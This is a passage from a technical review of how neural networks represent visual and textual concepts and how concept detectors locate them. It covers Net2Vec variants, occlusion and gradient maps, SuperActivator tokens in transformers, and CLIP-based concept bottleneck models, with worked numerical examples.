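Schwalbe wanted detectors for body parts, since someone checking a pedestrian detector may need to know whether it represents legs and arms. Net2Vec's thresholds were impractical because computing them requires loading the activations of the whole dataset into memory. Leaving the thresholds out did not affect test performance. Without them, the body-part detector is a weighted sum of the raw activations, so it can use how strongly each filter responds.

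Schwalbe also replaced the weighted cross-entropy with Dice loss, which measures overlap directly:

Dice loss = 1 − 2 × (sum of the scores inside the mask) / (sum of all scores + number of pixels in the mask)

Take the concept with 500 pixels out of 10,000 again, and a map that contains only scores of 0 and 1.

| What the detector marks | Weighted errors (α = 0.95) | Dice loss | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
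| Nothing | 475 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Every pixel | 475 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| The concept and 500 background pixels | 25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Exactly the concept | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

A mask twice as large as the concept scores almost perfectly on the weighted count, but its Dice loss is still a third of the maximum, so training continues to shrink the mask.

With the new settings, detectors for body parts clearly followed the true shapes instead of covering the whole image. Dice loss may not explain all of the improvement, because Schwalbe also switched to the Adam optimiser, used batches of 8 images instead of 64 and raised the learning rate tenfold.

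Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2020), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, had already combined Dice loss with balanced cross-entropy, giving Dice loss five times the weight. Dice loss rewards overlap, and cross-entropy keeps individual pixels accurate. Rabold et al. trained detectors for eyes, noses and mouths on artificially rearranged faces.

### Larger windows

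A Net2Vec detector scores each cell of the activation grid separately. If the concept is larger than the image area that influences one cell, the detector may learn a local texture, such as skin, instead of the shape of a nose. Schwalbe's 2022 review describes computing the weighted sum over a window of several cells as a remedy. With a window of 3 by 3 cells, a detector for a layer with 256 filters has 2,304 weights instead of 256.

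Rabold and colleagues matched the window to the size of the concept. They trained the detector to predict whether a window centred on a given cell overlaps an instance of the concept by more than a set threshold. The resulting map marks suitable window positions, and they adapted the masks in the same way before computing set IoU. Their scores, which all exceed 0.22 in the best layers, are therefore not comparable with Net2Vec's.

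Schwalbe tested larger windows for body parts in 2021. They brought some improvement but rarely changed which layer was best, and Schwalbe concluded that they were unnecessary. Using different window sizes also makes some concept vectors impossible to compare. A "leg" vector for a tall window and an "eye" vector for a small one have different numbers of weights, so their cosine similarity is undefined.

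### Upsampling after the sigmoid

The activation grid is coarser than the mask, so the detector's output has to be stretched to match it. Net2Vec stretched the weighted sums and then applied the sigmoid. Rabold and colleagues applied the sigmoid first, because stretching first gives too much influence to pixels at the edge of a detected region.

Suppose two neighbouring cells have sums of 6 and −2, which correspond to scores of 0.998 and 0.119. Stretching first gives the pixel halfway between them a sum of 2 and a score of 0.88. The edge of the mask then lies three quarters of the way towards the second cell, only because the first sum is so large. Applying the sigmoid first gives the halfway pixel the average of the two scores, 0.56, and the edge lies slightly past the middle. This order limits how far a cell with a very large sum can extend the mask into its neighbours.

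### Averaging several runs

Training the same detector twice can produce two different concept vectors. If a gap separates the concept's activations from the background's, many boundaries divide them equally well, and the starting weights and the order of the images determine which one training finds. This matters when someone uses the vector itself, for example to compare two concepts.

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, measure how consistent a concept's vector is by training it several times and averaging the cosine similarities of all pairs. A detector can be consistently wrong, so stability also has to reflect accuracy. They calculate it by multiplying consistency by the detector's average F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms. For example, a consistency of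 0.8 and an F1 score of 0.9 give a stability of 0.72.

The study used detectors that take a whole layer as input, and first aggregating the activations into fewer numbers made these detectors more stable. A detector for ResNet-18's last convolutional layer has 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 weights if it takes the whole layer and 512 if it takes one cell at a time. Detectors trained on masks may therefore be more stable even without aggregation, though the study did not test this.

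To reduce the remaining variation, Rabold and colleagues trained 15 detectors for each concept and layer, divided each detector's vector by its length, and averaged the results. Without the division, a long vector would dominate the average. For example, the plain average of (10, 0) and (0, 1) is (5, 0.5), which points almost the same way as the first vector, while the average after dividing by length is (0.5, 0.5). Each detector's offset has to be divided by the same length to keep its boundary in place. The averaged detectors performed about as well as a typical single run or slightly better, so the main benefit is a more repeatable vector.

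### Choosing the layer

No layer is best for every concept. Bau and colleagues found mostly colours and textures in the early layers and more objects and parts in the last one. Fong and Vedaldi's detectors generally improved with depth, with colours as the main exception.

Later studies disagree about which layers are best for locating parts. Schwalbe located body parts best in late layers, while Rabold and colleagues located eyes, noses and mouths best in the earlier of the layers they tried, after excluding layers whose cells cover too little of the image. This may be partly because the faces were all similar in size, while the people in Schwalbe's photographs were not. People therefore have to train detectors on several layers and choose the one that scores best on separate validation images.

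Later layers usually have coarser grids, which limits how precisely a detector can locate a concept. If a cell corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels and an eye measures 16 by 16, marking the right cell gives an IoU of 256/1,024, or 0.25, before any smoothing. Fong and Vedaldi found this effect when comparing GoogLeNet with VGG16. GoogLeNet's last layer, which has a 7 by 7 grid, did worse than VGG16's last layer, which has a 14 by 14 grid, but an earlier GoogLeNet layer with a 14 by 14 grid did better than VGG16.

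The grid can cause a low IoU even when the network represents the concept well. For small concepts, it helps to compare the IoU with the highest value the grid allows.

### Concepts that vary in size

A network might represent a leg that fills half a photograph differently from one that covers only a few pixels. Schwalbe tested this on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators had marked people's joints. Schwalbe used the joints to estimate each person's height in pixels and to draw rough masks for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes, then trained some detectors on people at all distances and others only on people who were far away, at a middle distance or close.

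The specialised detectors were no better overall than the general one, and sometimes worse, even on people of the size they were trained for. In the best layers, their vectors had a cosine similarity of more than 0.7 with the general vector, and the vectors for distant people differed the most. Schwalbe concludes that the networks represent body parts mostly independently of size. If so, one general detector is enough for these concepts, although vectors with a similarity of 0.7 can still differ in ways that matter.

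Large windows bring the problem back, because a window that fits a nearby face is too big for a distant one. Rabold and colleagues say their method needs concepts that vary little in size. They suggest training one detector per size category and merging the results.

### When one vector is not enough

A weighted sum of filters can detect a concept whose examples vary in size or other ways, because it can give positive weights to several unrelated filters. It fails when combinations of filters matter. Suppose nearby cars activate only filter one, distant cars activate only filter two, trucks activate both, and the road activates neither. To detect both kinds of car but not the road, the detector needs weights that make either filter sufficient. Trucks then score even higher than cars, so no choice of weights and offset can detect both kinds of car while rejecting trucks and the road.

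To see how varied a concept is inside a network, Mikriukov and colleagues train a separate vector, called a local concept embedding, for every image. They use almost the same method as Net2Vec, but each vector only has to separate the concept from the background of one photograph. Small groups of random images would not work because common forms of the concept would outweigh rare ones. For example, if 10 out of 100 car photographs show distant cars, a random sample of ten will contain seven or more of them less than once in a million draws.

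The researchers then group similar vectors step by step and average each group. For "car", this produced separate groups for near, middle-distance and far cars in two object detectors, DETR and YOLOv5. In four classifiers, it produced only the near and middle-distance groups. The researchers suggest this is because the classifiers had learned mainly from photographs in which one object fills the picture, and because their coarse late layers lose distant cars. The number of groups also depends partly on how finely the researchers chose to divide them by hand.

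Grouping the vectors of several concepts together shows which concepts a network confuses. The vectors for cars, trucks and buses overlapped in all the networks, partly because "truck" covers everything from vans to semi-trailers, and partly because some vehicles were wrongly labelled twice, with nearly identical masks as a car and as a truck. Vectors far from all others of the same concept also pointed to bad masks, such as one that covered only the outline of a capybara.

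Local vectors also encode the background. The vectors closest to that of a cat beside a monitor came from other cats beside monitors or laptops. The groups for "person" corresponded partly to activities such as tennis and skiing. A group may therefore reflect where the photographs were taken as much as how the concept looks.

The table gives the average IoU for 19 concepts from MS COCO in the last layer tested of each network.

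| Main model | Best single filter | Net2Vec, 16 filters | Net2Vec, all filters | Average of all local vectors | Best-matching group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 (convolutional) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| YOLOv5 (convolutional) | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| DETR (transformer) | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
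| ViT (transformer) | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| SWIN (transformer) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The individual local vectors scored higher than most of these, between 0.52 and 0.67, but they were tested on the images they were trained on. For the convolutional networks, group averages were slightly better than Net2Vec. This comparison probably overstates their performance, because it uses the best-matching group, and a user with a new image would not know which group that is. For the transformers, Net2Vec was better in the last layer, though not in every earlier one. A single vector trained on all images is still a good default for detecting a concept, and local vectors are more useful for finding what it misses.

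### Vision transformers

Vision transformers cut the image into patches and process a list of vectors, one per patch, so their activations don't come as a grid. Mikriukov and colleagues drop the extra vector that some transformers use to collect information about the whole image, and arrange the rest in a grid that matches the patches' positions. The ViT model in their tests uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 vectors, or a grid of 14 by 14. Training then proceeds as for a convolutional network, with each component of the vectors treated as a filter.

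The grid is less reliable than a convolutional one because a transformer's self-attention lets any patch draw on any other, however distant. The vector for a patch of sky could contain information about a bird elsewhere in the picture, and the concept map would then show the bird in the wrong place. The Net2Vec scores of 0.52 to 0.59 in the table suggest that most of the information about these concepts stays near the right patches, at least for whole objects such as cars and dogs. The comparison did not include object parts.

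Some transformer layers don't work with this method. SWIN restricts attention to small windows in its early layers and merges patches as it goes deeper. Training a local vector failed for 96.7% of images in the first layer tested and 6.7% in the last. The researchers think that an object spread over several windows has no consistent representation in the early layers. The vectors in DETR's decoder correspond to learned object queries rather than image patches, so they can't be rearranged into a spatial map.

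## Deriving a position from a concept score

Detectors trained on masks produce a map directly, but those trained on presence labels often return one number for the whole image. Locating the concept then requires a second step that traces the number back to the pixels. Transformers seem to offer a shortcut because they keep a separate vector for each image patch or piece of text, and a concept vector can score each of these directly.

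### Gradients through the largest weights

Lucieri and colleagues designed Concept Localization Maps for detectors that return a single score. They train a linear presence detector on one layer, as Kim and colleagues did, and derive a map from it in one of two ways.

The first way uses gradients, which measure how much an output would change if one input number changed slightly. One backward pass through a network gives the gradient for every pixel. Lucieri and colleagues keep only the activations whose weights in the detector are among the largest 10% by absolute value, then compute how strongly each pixel affects these activations. They repeat the calculation 15 times with random noise added to the image, because gradients for a single image tend to be patchy. One version, SmoothGrad-Squared, averages the squared gradients, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the gradients.

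SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad can rank pixels differently. Suppose a pixel has gradients of 2, −1 and 2 in three runs. SmoothGrad-Squared gives it (4 + 1 + 4)/3 = 3, and VarGrad gives it 2. A second pixel with a gradient of 2 in every run gets 4 from SmoothGrad-Squared but 0 from VarGrad, even though its influence is steadier.

Both versions discard the sign of the gradient, and the published formula uses the detector's weights only to select activations. A pixel that lowers the concept score can therefore look as bright as one that raises it. This may be one reason the gradient maps often highlighted the wrong shape.

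### Covering the image piece by piece

The second way is occlusion. A black square of 30 by 30 pixels moves across the image in steps of 10 pixels, and the detector scores the image again at each position. A large drop in the score suggests that the square is hiding the concept.

Suppose an "ellipse" detector gives an image a score of 0.90, and we divide the image into nine cells. The table shows the score after covering each cell, with the drop in brackets. The numbers are invented.

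| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.90 (0.00) | 0.88 (0.02) | 0.92 (−0.02) |
| Centre | 0.85 (0.05) | 0.25 (0.65) | 0.60 (0.30) |
| Bottom | 0.89 (0.01) | 0.80 (0.10) | 0.90 (0.00) |

The drops in score form the concept map. Here the ellipse probably lies in the central cell and extends to the right. Covering the top right cell raised the "ellipse" score slightly, so something there may have been lowering it.

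Occlusion can miss a concept that appears twice. If the image contains two ellipses, covering one leaves the other visible, and the score may hardly change at either position. The score can also change little when it starts near 1. If covering a cell lowers the weighted sum from 6 to 3, the score after the logistic function falls only from 0.998 to 0.953. Measuring the drop in the weighted sum instead avoids this second problem.

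The size of the square limits the detail in the map. Any square that touches the concept can lower the score, so the map can extend almost 30 pixels beyond the concept on every side. A smaller square gives more detail but needs more positions. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the settings above already require 20 × 20 = 400 passes through the network.

### A test on artificial lesions

Lucieri and colleagues tested both approaches on SCDB (Simple Concept DataBase), a dataset of 7,500 artificial images that they modelled on photographs of skin lesions. Each image shows a large coloured shape, the "lesion", on a black background. Smaller shapes inside it, such as stars and hexagons, stand for the signs a dermatologist looks for. These smaller shapes are partly transparent and can overlap.

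Combinations of the small shapes determine which of two classes an image belongs to. For example, a hexagon with a star indicates the first class, and a star with a tripod indicates the second. Crosses and lines also appear but are unrelated to the class, and other shapes outside the lesion serve as distractions. A separate set of 6,000 images is used to train detectors for the ten small shapes.

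To compare a map with the concept's true position, the researchers marked the brightest 2% of the map's pixels and measured recall, the share of the concept mask that the marked pixels covered. Average recall was 68% for occlusion, compared with 38% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 36% for VarGrad, which are both gradient methods. With occlusion, recall was above 80% for most of the shapes that determine the class. It must have been lower for the shapes that don't affect the class, as one would expect if the network has little reason to represent them.

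Occlusion again gave the best average IoU, but it was only 26%. This figure depends on the choice of threshold and on the masks, which are circles drawn around each shape. An equilateral triangle fills 41% of the circle around it, so a map that matched the triangle exactly would get an IoU of 41%.

The study leaves open whether better concept detection goes with better localisation. Localisation improved from VGG16 to ResNet50 to SE-ResNeXt-50, the most complex of the three networks. In the paper's table, the accuracy of the presence detectors falls in the same order, from 85.7% to 81.1% to 72.8%, but according to the text, the more complex networks have better concept representations. Either the table or the text appears to be wrong.

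### Maps that correct a concept's name

Lucieri and colleagues then used their maps on a network that classified celebrity photographs as male or female with 98.6% accuracy. The photographs come from CelebA, which has labels for whether each of 40 attributes is present in a face but no masks showing where, so they could only judge the maps by eye.

The maps indicated that the network doesn't distinguish sideburns, goatees and moustaches, although the detectors for facial hair were all more than 80% accurate. The "sideburns" detector located beards in general, and the maps for "goatee" and "moustache" rarely differed. The researchers think the network learned a general representation of facial hair because the style doesn't help to tell men from women. An explanation that named sideburns would be more specific than anything the network appears to represent.

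Results for other concepts varied. Occlusion placed "lipstick" on the lips, while the gradient maps often included the cheeks. Occlusion also located "bald" almost perfectly, but the detector often misclassified hats as baldness, and the gradient maps for "bald" failed completely. Every method produced poor maps for "hat".

### What a black patch adds

Occlusion is meant only to remove information from a region, but a black square also adds a dark object with sharp edges. Lucieri and colleagues acknowledge that such changes take the image outside the range the network was trained on and can distort its output. The problem is probably milder in SCDB than in photographs, because SCDB images have a black background.

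A black square on a bald forehead could look like hair or a hat. The "bald" score would then fall partly because of this resemblance, and the map would exaggerate the forehead's importance. For a concept such as "rectangle" or "black", the square could itself be an example of the concept and raise the score.

One way to check for this is to repeat the procedure with grey or blurred squares and trust only the regions that appear each time. Another is to cover parts of images that don't contain the concept. If the score changes much there too, the detector is reacting to the square.

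Lucieri and colleagues suggest inpainting, which OCCAM later used to remove whole concepts. This avoids the dark square but can put back what the square was meant to hide, since the most plausible filling for a covered mouth is another mouth.

### One score per token

Tokens are the image patches or pieces of text that a transformer processes. The simplest way to score a token is to take the dot product of its vector z with the concept vector v:

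token score = z · v = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₙvₙ

For v = (0.6, 0.8), a token with activations (2, 1) scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, and one with activations (−1, 0.5) scores −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. This score is the weighted sum from the basic linear detector, without the offset or the logistic function. Computing the score for every token gives a concept map without gradients or repeated passes.

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined how far such maps can be trusted. Its main experiments used linear detectors on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta that accepts images and text. One photograph shows a dog reflected in a car mirror. The maps for "animal" and "person" both highlight the reflection, although there is no person in the picture. In the map for "car", many patches of the car score no higher than the background.

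To measure the problem, the researchers set a threshold that only 2% of tokens from images without the concept exceeded. They then calculated the share of tokens labelled with the concept that scored above it. On photographs labelled with materials such as wood and glass, this share rose through the early layers and levelled off at about 40% on average, so the other 60% of labelled tokens were hard to tell from background. The shares were generally lower for text.

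Some of this overlap may come from the labels. A mask for "car" includes patches of plain dark paint that would look the same on a piano. In a sentence labelled "gratitude", words such as "that" and "for" also get that label.

Attention can also give a patch a score for a concept that appears elsewhere in the image. In each layer, an attention head adds a weighted mixture of information from other tokens to each token's vector. Suppose a patch of grass has a "dog" score of 0 and gives 10% of its attention to a dog patch with a score of 5. If the head copies this information unchanged, the grass patch's "dog" score rises to 0.5.

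Because of this leakage, Goldberg and colleagues took their background tokens only from images without the concept. Their comparison therefore tests whether a high score shows that the concept is somewhere in the image, not whether the high-scoring token lies on the concept.

### How attention separates the highest scores

Although most scores are unreliable, a few tokens usually score far above the background. Goldberg and colleagues call these tokens SuperActivators and offer a mathematical explanation for them. It concerns attention heads that respond to a concept in two ways: tokens with high concept scores attend to each other, and the head then adds to their scores. For such a head, the score s of token i changes as follows:

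new sᵢ = sᵢ + λ(αᵢ₁s₁ + αᵢ₂s₂ + … + αᵢₙsₙ)

Here αᵢⱼ is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. It is proportional to exp(γsᵢsⱼ), so it is largest when both scores are high. The constant γ sets how strongly the concept directs attention, and λ sets how much the head adds.

The table shows the results of applying this formula repeatedly to 100 tokens, with γ and λ both set to 1. At the start, 98 background tokens score 0, one token scores 1 and another scores 2.

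| Times applied | Each background token | Second-highest token | Highest token | Highest divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.16 | 2.73 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.72 | 5.28 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 6.93 | 10.56 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.87 | 17.49 | 21.13 | 1.2 |

In the first step, the highest-scoring token gives 34% of its attention to itself, while the second-highest gives it only 7%. As a result, the highest token's lead over the second grows by 57%, and the second token's lead over the background grows by only 13%.

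After two steps this reverses. The second token now gives almost all its attention to the highest-scoring one, so both gain nearly the same amount and the ratio between them falls towards 1. The background tokens catch up more slowly, but after four steps they exceed the highest token's starting score. The process singles out a few tokens at first, but with enough steps it spreads the concept to all of them.

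Goldberg and colleagues prove that, in general, each step multiplies the gap between two scores by 1 + λγV, where V is the variance of all the scores, weighted by attention and averaged over the gap. If a few scores are much higher than the rest, gaps near the top grow faster than gaps lower down. They argue that the later levelling-out does not become dominant in real networks, because these have too few layers and too much interference from other components.

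The proof assumes an uneven distribution of scores and, as the researchers acknowledge, does not explain how it arises. It also treats the rest of each layer as limited noise, so it guarantees growth only for gaps that are already large compared with the full range of scores.

Experiments on real models support the argument. Every concept had at least one attention head of the required kind in every model tested, and the median was six. The researchers removed these heads one by one and measured the gap between the top 5% of scores and those near the middle. For 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, the gap shrank more than when they removed heads in random order. The heads evidently contribute to the gap, but the experiment does not show that they account for most of it.

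### Deciding presence from the highest score

If the highest scores are the most reliable, a detector can ignore the rest. Goldberg and colleagues report a concept as present if at least one token exceeds a threshold, which they choose for each concept on validation data. This is the same as comparing the maximum token score to the threshold, and earlier researchers had also used the maximum. Goldberg and colleagues add an explanation of why it works and measurements of how few tokens matter.

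The threshold has to be strict. If an image has 256 patches, a threshold that 2% of background tokens exceed would still let through about five patches in an average image without the concept.

The table gives F1 scores for linear detectors on the Llama model. The averages give more weight to common concepts.

| Dataset | Mean of all tokens | Summary vector | Asking the model | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
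| COCO (everyday photographs) | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Pascal (objects and parts) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| OpenSurfaces (materials) | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| PERSUADE (student essays) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (software reviews) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (Reddit comments) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The highest-scoring token gave the best result on all six datasets, beating the next best method by 0.14 on COCO and 0.10 on GoEmotions. It came first in 47 of 48 comparisons across two models per dataset and four kinds of concept vector. "Asking the model" means giving it the input and asking whether the concept is present, so a stronger model might do much better in that column.

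Averaging fails when a concept occupies little of the input. If 5 of an image's 100 tokens score 4 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.2. An image where every token vaguely resembles the concept and scores 0.3 has a higher mean. Taking the maximum instead ranks the two images correctly.

Goldberg and colleagues also varied the threshold to see how many of the labelled tokens are useful. For most concepts, F1 peaked when only the top 5% to 10% of these tokens could pass. A lower threshold let in more tokens that belonged to the concept, but also enough false positives to reduce F1. Using 10% for every concept, without tuning, still beat the best alternative on seven of eight datasets. The exception was PERSUADE, where F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.52.

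The maximum was not always best. On a dataset of sarcastic posts, it came first in only one of eight comparisons, and the cause is unclear. It also had no advantage on images when the concept vectors came from sparse autoencoders, which learn many features without labels. Sparse autoencoders are trained to activate only a few features at a time, which may already remove much of the weak background activity.

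### From a few high scores to a region

The highest-scoring tokens outline a concept poorly because there are so few of them. Most inputs with a concept had at most one SuperActivator for every five labelled tokens. If one in five of a car's tokens exceeds the threshold and no tokens outside the car do, the marked region has an IoU of only 0.2, even though every marked token is on the car. Deciding whether a concept is present therefore needs a different threshold from outlining where it is.

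Goldberg and colleagues use the high-scoring tokens as a starting point instead. They average the vectors of the SuperActivators in one image to get a local concept vector, which describes the dog in that image rather than dogs in general. They then apply attribution methods, which estimate how much each input token contributes to the similarity between the image's tokens and a target vector. Some of the nine methods they tried use gradients, and others, such as LIME and RISE, hide parts of the input, as occlusion does.

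Maps for the local vector did as well as or better than maps for the ordinary concept vector in 96% of comparisons on the six main datasets. The comparisons used only inputs that contained the concept and at least one SuperActivator. In one COCO photograph, the map for the ordinary "person" vector spread over jars and pans, while the local vector's map concentrated on the person. Most gains were small, however. With the Llama model's linear detectors on COCO, they ranged from 0 to 0.06.

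The appendix allows a comparison with the simpler option of using the raw token scores as the map. The table shows F1 against human labels for the Llama model's linear detectors. The last two columns give the best of the nine attribution methods on each dataset.

| Dataset | Raw token scores | Best map, ordinary vector | Best map, local vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Pascal | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
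| OpenSurfaces | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| PERSUADE | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| El Capitan | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| GoEmotions | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

For a single region, an F1 of 0.65 corresponds to an IoU of 0.48, and 0.55 to 0.38. The raw scores were clearly better on COCO and GoEmotions, and the attribution maps on the other four datasets. The comparison favours attribution, since a user would have to choose one of the nine methods in advance. The result also depends on the model. With CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, raw scores were also better on Pascal, at 0.67 against 0.55.

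Raw scores are a sensible first choice because they take almost no compute. Attribution is worth trying where labelled examples show that it helps, as they do for materials. Using the local vector for the raw scores lowered F1 on COCO from 0.65 to 0.50, so it is not a good compromise.

Goldberg and colleagues also found that their local maps were more faithful to the concept score, because adding or removing the highlighted tokens changed the measured similarity more. The tests did not measure whether the same tokens affected the model's answer.

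### Locating concepts in text

Token scores work the same way for language, with words or parts of words in place of patches. The three text datasets used by Goldberg and colleagues contain different kinds of concepts. In reviews of the operating system OS X El Capitan, the concepts are topics such as "download" and "mail", which particular words often reveal. In the student essays, the concepts are "counterclaim" and "rebuttal", which depend on a passage's role in the argument. In the Reddit comments, the concepts are emotions.

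The positions in GoEmotions are partly artificial. The original dataset labels whole comments, so the researchers had GPT-4o write neutral sentences around each comment and treated the comment as the location of the emotion. In one example, a sentence about recycling plastics precedes a comment thanking someone for teaching the writer something. A detector could find many of these locations by distinguishing human writing from GPT-4o's, without recognising the emotion. This shortcut helps less with deciding which emotion is present, because comments expressing other emotions are also surrounded by GPT-4o's sentences.

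Most language models, including Llama, process each token using only that token and the ones before it, so a word's concept score can't reflect what comes later. In the sentence "She stayed late every night because she wanted the director's job", an "ambition" detector may respond only near the end, although a person would mark the whole sentence.

In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues followed such scores through whole stories. They trained linear detectors for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy on pairs of short texts with similar sentence structure, one with the concept and one without. In one pair for ambition, the speaker in the first text is aiming for a million followers, while the speaker in the second needs the followers to see something. The similar structure makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising a style of sentence.

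They then wrote 50 stories for each concept with the help of a language model. Each story has three paragraphs of ten sentences, joined by two linking sentences, and only the linking sentences express the concept. The detectors scored the activations after every word. Averaged over the 50 stories, the "ambition" score in Llama-3-8B rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell below 0.5 afterwards. The model's activations tracked where the concept appeared, even though each activation could draw on all the earlier text.

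The averages don't show how well this works in a single story. Abdelwahab and colleagues aligned the stories sentence by sentence and smoothed the curve over ten words. They did not report how often the detector found the exact boundaries. The scores were also less steady at the beginning of sentences, partly because the meaning was not yet clear and partly because of the alignment.

A second version of the detector used the average of all activations up to the current word, and its scores no longer showed the pattern. By the second linking sentence, the average covers 22 sentences, only two of which express the concept. On the short training texts, though, averaging had worked better than using the last token in most layers. It reached 87% accuracy for ambition even on the model's initial word vectors, before any layer had combined them. So accuracy on short examples does not reliably predict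 whether a detector can locate a concept in a long text.

For concepts that belong to whole passages, locating the passage may be enough. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) averaged Mistral-7B's activations over chunks of text, mostly paragraphs, and trained simple classifiers to recognise the genre. The classifiers reached an F1 of 0.98 on five genres, such as narrative and code, in texts written mainly by an instruction-tuned version of the same model. They reached 0.71 on eight categories of web page, which overlapped even though each text had only one label. Both scores were higher than those obtained from a copy of the model with random weights. Classifying a document chunk by chunk would show which paragraphs are instructions or narrative, but not which words make them so.

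## Using vision-language and segmentation models as detectors

Vision-language models can detect a concept without labelled examples of it. Most of this work uses CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text, and gives a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. To look for beaks, one embeds the image and the phrase "a photo of a beak", and uses the cosine similarity of the two embeddings as the presence score.

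Comparing CLIP's embeddings of an image and a phrase gives a single number for the whole image. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) gets a map by drawing a thin red circle on the image, which shifts CLIP's embedding towards whatever the circle surrounds. It makes 49 copies of the image, each with the circle at a different point of a 7 by 7 grid, and compares each copy with the phrase. The 49 similarities form the concept map.

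The circle hides almost nothing, unlike the black squares used for occlusion, but the rest of the picture still influences every score. The map is also coarse. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the circles are 64 pixels wide with centres 37 pixels apart, so they overlap, and a small part such as an eye affects several cells.

People usually rescale a map for display so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Suppose three cells of a bird photograph have "beak" similarities of 0.21, 0.24 and 0.20. Rescaling turns these into 0.25, 1 and 0. Three cells of a car photograph with "beak" similarities of 0.181, 0.184 and 0.180 also become 0.25, 1 and 0. A bright spot on a rescaled map therefore doesn't show that the concept is present, and deciding whether it is requires the original similarities.

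### SALF-CBM

Benou and Riklin Raviv use these maps to train SALF-CBM, a concept bottleneck model that also shows positions. It starts from an existing network, called the backbone, and takes four steps:

1. A GPT model lists the important features of each class, the things often seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. A filter discards phrases that are too long, too close to a class name or to each other, or absent from the training images. This leaves 370 concepts for the CUB birds and 4,741 for ImageNet.
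2. CLIP and the red circles produce a map of every concept for every training image.
3. A linear detector for each concept learns to reproduce CLIP's maps from the backbone's activations, one grid cell at a time.
4. The model pools each concept map into one number, and a new linear classifier learns to predict the class from these numbers. A penalty sets most of its weights to zero, so that each class depends on few concepts.

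For each concept and grid position, the loss in step 3 compares the detector's scores across all training images with CLIP's. It subtracts the mean from each list of scores, cubes the results, and measures the cosine similarity between the two lists. Cubing emphasises clear matches, since an image three times as far above the mean as another counts 27 times as much. After training, the model no longer needs CLIP or the circles.

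The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. "Sparse" means that most weights in the last layer are zero. LF-CBM is an earlier bottleneck model that also learns from CLIP but has no maps.

| Model | CUB (birds) | Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, sparse | 75.96 | 38.46 | 74.35 |
| LF-CBM, sparse | 74.31 | 43.68 | 71.95 |
| SALF-CBM, sparse | 74.35 | 46.73 | 75.32 |
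| Ordinary network, all weights | 76.70 | 48.56 | 76.13 |
| SALF-CBM, all weights | 76.21 | 49.38 | 76.26 |

The bottleneck evidently reduces accuracy only slightly, but the results with all weights are almost no evidence of whether the concepts are right. The concept detectors and the final classifier are both linear, so if the pooling is an average, together they amount to one linear classifier on the backbone's averaged activations, which is also how an ordinary network ends. With 4,741 concepts and only 2,048 activations per cell, even randomly chosen concept vectors could reach about the same accuracy on ImageNet. The sparse results are better evidence, because a few random vectors would probably not be enough to identify a class.

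Benou and Riklin Raviv tested how well SALF-CBM's maps locate objects, using 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which annotators had outlined the main object. The maps reached a mean IoU of 58.3%, compared with 55.8% for FullGrad, the best of six heatmap methods, although FullGrad had higher average precision (88.4% against 85.3%). Benou and Riklin Raviv trained a separate version for this test, whose concepts were phrases like "An image of a goose", one for each class, so the result concerns whole objects rather than the parts and attributes that an explanation would name.

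In a study of SALF-CBM, 25 people looked at the images that most activated a concept and rated whether the images shared that concept. SALF-CBM's concepts got higher ratings than automatically named units of the ordinary network. This is evidence that the concepts are named correctly, but not that they are located correctly in the image.

Because the maps feed into the decision, users can change the decision by editing them. In one example, the model labelled a photograph of a traffic light "parking meter", and its maps showed mostly sign-related concepts on the lights. Raising the maps for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that region corrected the label. A still photograph can't show an ability to change colour, so the detector for the second concept must have learned something else associated with the phrase. As with any converted network, the explanation applies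 to SALF-CBM, not to the original network.

### CE-FAM

*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a branch. For ResNet-50, the branch averages each activation map from four layers over the image, which gives 256 + 512 + 1,024 + 2,048 = 3,840 numbers. A small three-layer network learns to turn these into 512 numbers that match CLIP's embedding of the same image. The presence score for any phrase is the dot product of the branch's output and the phrase's embedding.

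The position comes from gradients. For each channel of a layer, CE-FAM computes how much the presence score would change if the channel's activations rose slightly, averages this over the image, and uses the result as the channel's weight:

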